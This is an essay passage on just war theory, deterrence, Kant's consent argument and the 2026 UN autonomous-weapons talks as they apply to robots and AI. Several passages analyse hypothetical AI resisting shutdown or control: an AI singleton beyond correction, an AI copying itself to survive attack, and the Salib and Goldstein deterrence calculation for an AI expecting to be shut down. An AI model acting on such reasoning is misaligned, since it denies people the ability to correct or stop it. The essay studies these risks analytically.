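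Enforcement would have the same weakness. Much of Lewis's account depends on people who were not involved in an attack, such as foreign legal advisers and international judges, being able to demand that a state stop and make reparation. Under a singleton, every judge would be subject to the power whose conduct they were reviewing.

National courts have a similar problem when they rule against their own governments, because they have no troops to enforce the ruling. President Nixon obeyed a Supreme Court order to hand over his White House tapes in 1974, when he was also facing impeachment by Congress. A world republic could preserve such pressure by holding elections and dividing power among offices, and it could put its own officials on trial. An AI that controlled its weapons directly would have no officials to try and would not fear removal.

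If an AI had no rival, the only reliable limits on it might be those its makers had built in. They could design it never to kill prisoners, for instance, and nobody would need to enforce the rule as long as the AI understood it as they did and never changed it. But they would have to get the rule right before the AI became supreme, because afterwards nobody could make it accept a correction.

### What governments have put in writing

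States largely agree that existing international law governs military AI, including during armed conflict. The Lieber Institute traces this view through UN resolutions and expert reports, according to which the law applies whatever technology is used. States disagree about whether the law is enough.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The May 2025 draft would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control well enough to obey the law, along with those that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It would regulate the rest. These rules would help with an AI acting for a state but much less with one acting for nobody, since the draft places no duties on machines.

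Diemer's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that 130 states reached a first agreement on restricting autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026. But the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

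The Swiss foreign ministry called the agreement "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as watered down. The experts now have a text to write, but any government can still block it under the consensus rule. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome, and on 24 November its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

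Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Like the phrase "in the loop", neither wording specifies how much control is enough.

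On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal, and G20 declarations are political commitments that no court can enforce.

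## Deterrence and just war theory without human fighters

Even where no court can enforce a rule, a government may hold back from war because its leaders think the war is wrong, fear the enemy's response or expect their own citizens to object. Just war theory, deterrence theory and Kant's argument about consent each explain one of these restraints, and all three assume that the fighters are people who can die.

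### Who may kill whom

Just war theory covers when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. In the traditional theory, these are separate questions. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), held that soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" each other, even if one side is the aggressor, and called this the moral equality of soldiers. In his view, people lose their right not to be attacked when they endanger others, as armed soldiers on both sides do.

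In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally act wrongly, even if they attack only other soldiers. He borrowed Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The robber can't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. An invading army seems to be in the same position. Walzer thought soldiers were different because their government conscripts them, deceives them and appeals to their loyalty, which leaves them little choice. McMahan answered that these pressures may excuse soldiers from punishment but don't give them a right to kill.

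His other main argument concerns proportionality. Soldiers have to weigh the harm they do against the good they achieve, but victory in an unjust war is not a good. A Nazi soldier could not justify killing people on the grounds that it helped the Nazis win. McMahan allows exceptions, for example when soldiers on the wrong side use force to stop their opponents from massacring civilians.

McMahan's view is hard to put into practice. If people become legitimate targets by being responsible for a wrongful threat, many conscripts may be too blameless to kill, while some civilians may be responsible enough to be targets. Most governments also believe their own cause is just. These are good reasons to keep laws of war that treat both sides equally, even if he is right about morality.

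### Killing without risk

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the Yale law professor Paul Kahn argued instead that soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other at risk and acts in self-defence. An army that can kill without any danger to itself therefore loses this justification and has to act more like a police force, which follows stricter rules about when to shoot.

Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, applied this argument to the United States, which lost nobody in combat during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Walzer had written of the same campaign, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." Kaempf saw two solutions. American soldiers could accept more risk, or the United States could fight without killing, by using non-lethal weapons or arresting its enemies.

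McMahan replied to both Walzer and Kahn in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012). If Walzer meant only that soldiers may not protect themselves by shifting danger onto civilians, McMahan largely agreed, but that is no objection to drones. Soldiers who intervene to stop a genocide are under no threat until they arrive, so under Kahn's principle the killers could take away the soldiers' right to use force simply by ignoring them. Kahn would allow intervention when two sides are already fighting, but that leaves out the victims who most need help, those who can't fight back.

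The philosopher Bradley Strawser thinks states have a duty not to expose their soldiers to lethal danger they could avoid, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, a state fighting a just war must use a drone instead of a piloted aircraft if the drone can do the same job. Strawser makes an exception for autonomous weapons because he thinks the moral objections to them are strong enough to override the principle.

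Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, wants to drop that exception. He counts trauma and guilt among the risks, and drone pilots face both even from Nevada. An autonomous weapon would also spread the blame for a wrongful death among designers, commanders and regulators. Riesen thinks this is better than leaving it all with one young soldier, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units.

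Spreading responsibility can also make mistakes more likely. Several people reviewed the school at Minab, and none corrected the database. Riesen answers that shared blame will not make a machine careless, but it could still make the people who supply its data careless.

Part of Kahn's argument still holds despite these replies. A side that runs no risk may still be entitled to kill, but it has fewer excuses for doing so. A soldier under fire may have to shoot quickly because waiting could be fatal, but a robot's operator has no such reason. Riesen points out that an army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold fire until the target is more certain, or use non-lethal weapons.

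### Enhanced soldiers and armies of robots

An implant that lets a soldier see through smoke could make him 100 times less likely to die than the conscript he is fighting. Walzer would still regard the two as equals, because each can kill the other. It is unclear how Kahn's principle would apply. Kaempf accepts that armies always try to make the risks unequal and asks how much inequality is too much, but does not settle on a limit. At Omdurman in 1898, British-led forces with machine guns killed 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48, a ratio of about 230 to one. Kaempf writes that nobody worried about the lack of risk then, because Europeans did not apply their rules of war to people they considered savages.

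For McMahan, a soldier's right to kill depends on whether his side's cause is just, so an implant would not change it. The implant might affect his excuse for fighting in an unjust war. He would find it harder to plead ignorance if it gave him better information about the war, but his claim that he had little choice would be stronger if his commanders could use it to alter his emotions.

An all-robot army is a harder case for Walzer. If it invades a country whose defenders can destroy the machines but can't reach the people who sent them, the defenders endanger nobody, so by Walzer's test they keep their right not to be attacked. His followers could reply that the defenders would kill human invaders if there were any. McMahan answered a similar point about soldiers whose army has not yet mobilised by arguing that if being ready to fight is enough to make someone a target, every civilian who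 would resist an invasion is also a target.

If the robots defend a country against human invaders, the invaders do threaten people, and both Walzer and McMahan would let the robots stop them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, might still object, because they suggest that killing soldiers with autonomous weapons disrespects those soldiers by breaking a "martial contract" between combatants. Yet a landmine also kills without anyone choosing the victim, and it is hard to see why using a more careful machine would be less respectful.

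McMahan's approach adapts best to machines because it is based on who is responsible for a wrongful threat, whether or not the people making it are in danger. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that someone would usually be responsible when a robot kills. Adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, even though the children act partly on their own, and officials who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible in the same way. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge. Simpson and Müller therefore think it matters more whether robots distribute the risks of war fairly than whether someone can always be blamed.

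### What a threat needs

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses that would outweigh its gains. It works only if the attacker values something the defender can destroy, believes the threat, and expects to keep what it values if it doesn't attack.

Suppose the party being deterred would gain 10 by attacking, but retaliation would destroy something worth 100 to it. If it thinks retaliation is 30% likely, it expects to lose 30 by attacking, so it has good reason not to. But if it also sees a 25% chance of losing the same thing by doing nothing, holding back reduces its expected loss by only 5. That is less than the 10 it would gain, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein make this point about an AI that already expects people to shut it down.

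This calculation requires goals but not fear. A state cannot deter an ordinary drone or a missile, because neither has goals of its own, but it can deter the government that would launch them. A machine with goals could respond to threats even if it felt nothing. The language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises had nothing at stake, yet they reasoned about whether threats were credible.

An AI that can copy itself is hard to threaten with death. If an enemy has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, it has a 59% chance of destroying all of five copies but only a 12% chance of destroying all of 20. But the copies may depend on something that is harder to duplicate. If all 20 get their electricity from the same two power stations, an enemy can threaten those stations. It can also threaten whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

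According to Simpson and Müller, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a robot until it can suffer and have its desires frustrated, and that by then its life would probably have moral value. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would then have no moral benefit. Deterrence could work earlier, since a machine might act to protect its goals long before it could suffer. But if deterring it required threatening it with suffering, people would have a moral reason not to carry out the threat.

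Nobody can overthrow a singleton, but its subjects may still be able to hurt it. A world government, for example, might make concessions to avoid losing a city to rebels or a year's production to a general strike. If the singleton were a machine that needed no human workers and could replace anything it lost, its subjects would have nothing to threaten.

### Threatening the people behind the machines

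Threats against people are enough to deter attacks by machines as long as those people control the machines, have something to lose and can't hide their part in an attack. A government that fights with robots still has military bases, factories and an economy to lose. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project are likewise meant to influence the people running it. Threats against people fail if an AI has escaped its owners' control, if nobody can trace a cyberattack, or if an automated weapon acts before its government can stop it.

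Robots may make a government harder to deter even when it stays in control. McMahan warns that weapons which protect soldiers in just wars may also weaken deterrence of unjust ones, because aggressors can use them too. Suppose a government values a province at 10 but would count its soldiers' deaths as a loss of 15, so it has no reason to invade. If robots could take the province at a loss of 4, the defender would have to threaten further losses of at least 6 to deter the invasion. It might threaten sanctions or attacks on weapons factories. But the most effective threat might be to harm the aggressor's civilians, which just war theory forbids.

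A defender can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail. This works against any attacker that wants to succeed, including one with no body and thousands of copies. Unlike a threat of retaliation, it doesn't require the defender to know what else the attacker values. This form of deterrence therefore depends least on the opponent being human, though a defender can't always make an attack fail.

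### Citizens who bear the costs

In *On Perpetual Peace*, Kant argued that a government's own citizens will hesitate to start a war if it requires their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and take on the debts. A ruler who treats the state as personal property, however, may go to war for trivial reasons because he loses none of his banquets or hunting trips. Robots would spare citizens the fighting but not necessarily the other burdens.

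The American scholar James Der Derian used the term "virtuous war" for high-tech war that its supporters see as clean and morally necessary. In a passage that Kaempf quotes, he described an ability and an "ethical imperative" to use violence "from a distance", with few casualties or none. This creates a problem for Kant's argument, because citizens have less reason to hesitate over a war that seems both right and low in casualties. Kaempf cites a calculation that serving in the 1991 Gulf War saved almost 300 American soldiers from dying in car accidents or murders at home.

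Citizens who accept a short war fought from a distance may also be committing themselves to a long occupation in which many more soldiers die. By Kaempf's figures, 40 American soldiers died in Afghanistan between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, by which time the Taliban government had fallen. By August 2012 the total was 1,961.

### Do fewer expected deaths raise support?

The strategist Singer worries about politicians who no longer have to send condolence letters to soldiers' families. James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist who quotes Singer in *The American Prospect*, has tested whether drones make the public more willing to use force.

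In an experiment described by Lawfare, Walsh asked people to rate their support for an attack on a four-point scale. Different versions described a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. Expected military casualties affected support, but expected civilian casualties seemed to matter most. In the *Prone to Drone* experiments, people saw drones as less risky than ground troops and supported military force more as a result.

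These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the drones themselves. Leaders may choose drones when a mission would be especially dangerous for troops, so people who read about a drone strike may picture a different conflict from people who read about a ground attack. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather determined whether the military used drones or ground troops. Support did not differ between the two.

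The results are compatible if people react to casualties they are told to expect but don't think much about casualties when told only which weapon the military will use. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, likewise call the effects of drones "important but nuanced". People also care about more than their own side's losses. In a March 2021 survey reported in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), respondents judged strikes by a combination of moral norms, including soldiers' safety, soldiers' courage and the protection of civilians.

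Most of this research is American, though Graig Klein of Leiden University and his co-authors questioned 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about moral and casualty-related arguments for drone strikes. Walsh's experiments were also about particular attacks, and people might react differently to a war in which robots replaced a whole army. Surveys of the public can't settle Singer's worry about politicians either, because a leader who believes that soldiers' deaths lose elections may be more willing to use drones even if voters would not have punished him.

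Riesen argues that people could make the same complaint about any weapon that makes war safer, so critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. McMahan suggests they might be, because weapons that launch themselves and choose their own targets could let a few people fight a war without asking anyone else. Until recently, a government had to persuade many soldiers to take part in a large war, and some of them might refuse if they thought it was unjust. Nuclear weapons already let a few people fight alone, but they are too dangerous for most purposes.

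Kant's argument still applies to the burdens of war that remain when robots do the fighting, provided that citizens bear those burdens and can refuse to go to war. A legislature could require a vote before its government sends robots to war, and could pay for the war with new taxes so that voters feel the cost at once. Kant wanted to forbid states from borrowing for foreign quarrels because easy credit made it too easy to fight.
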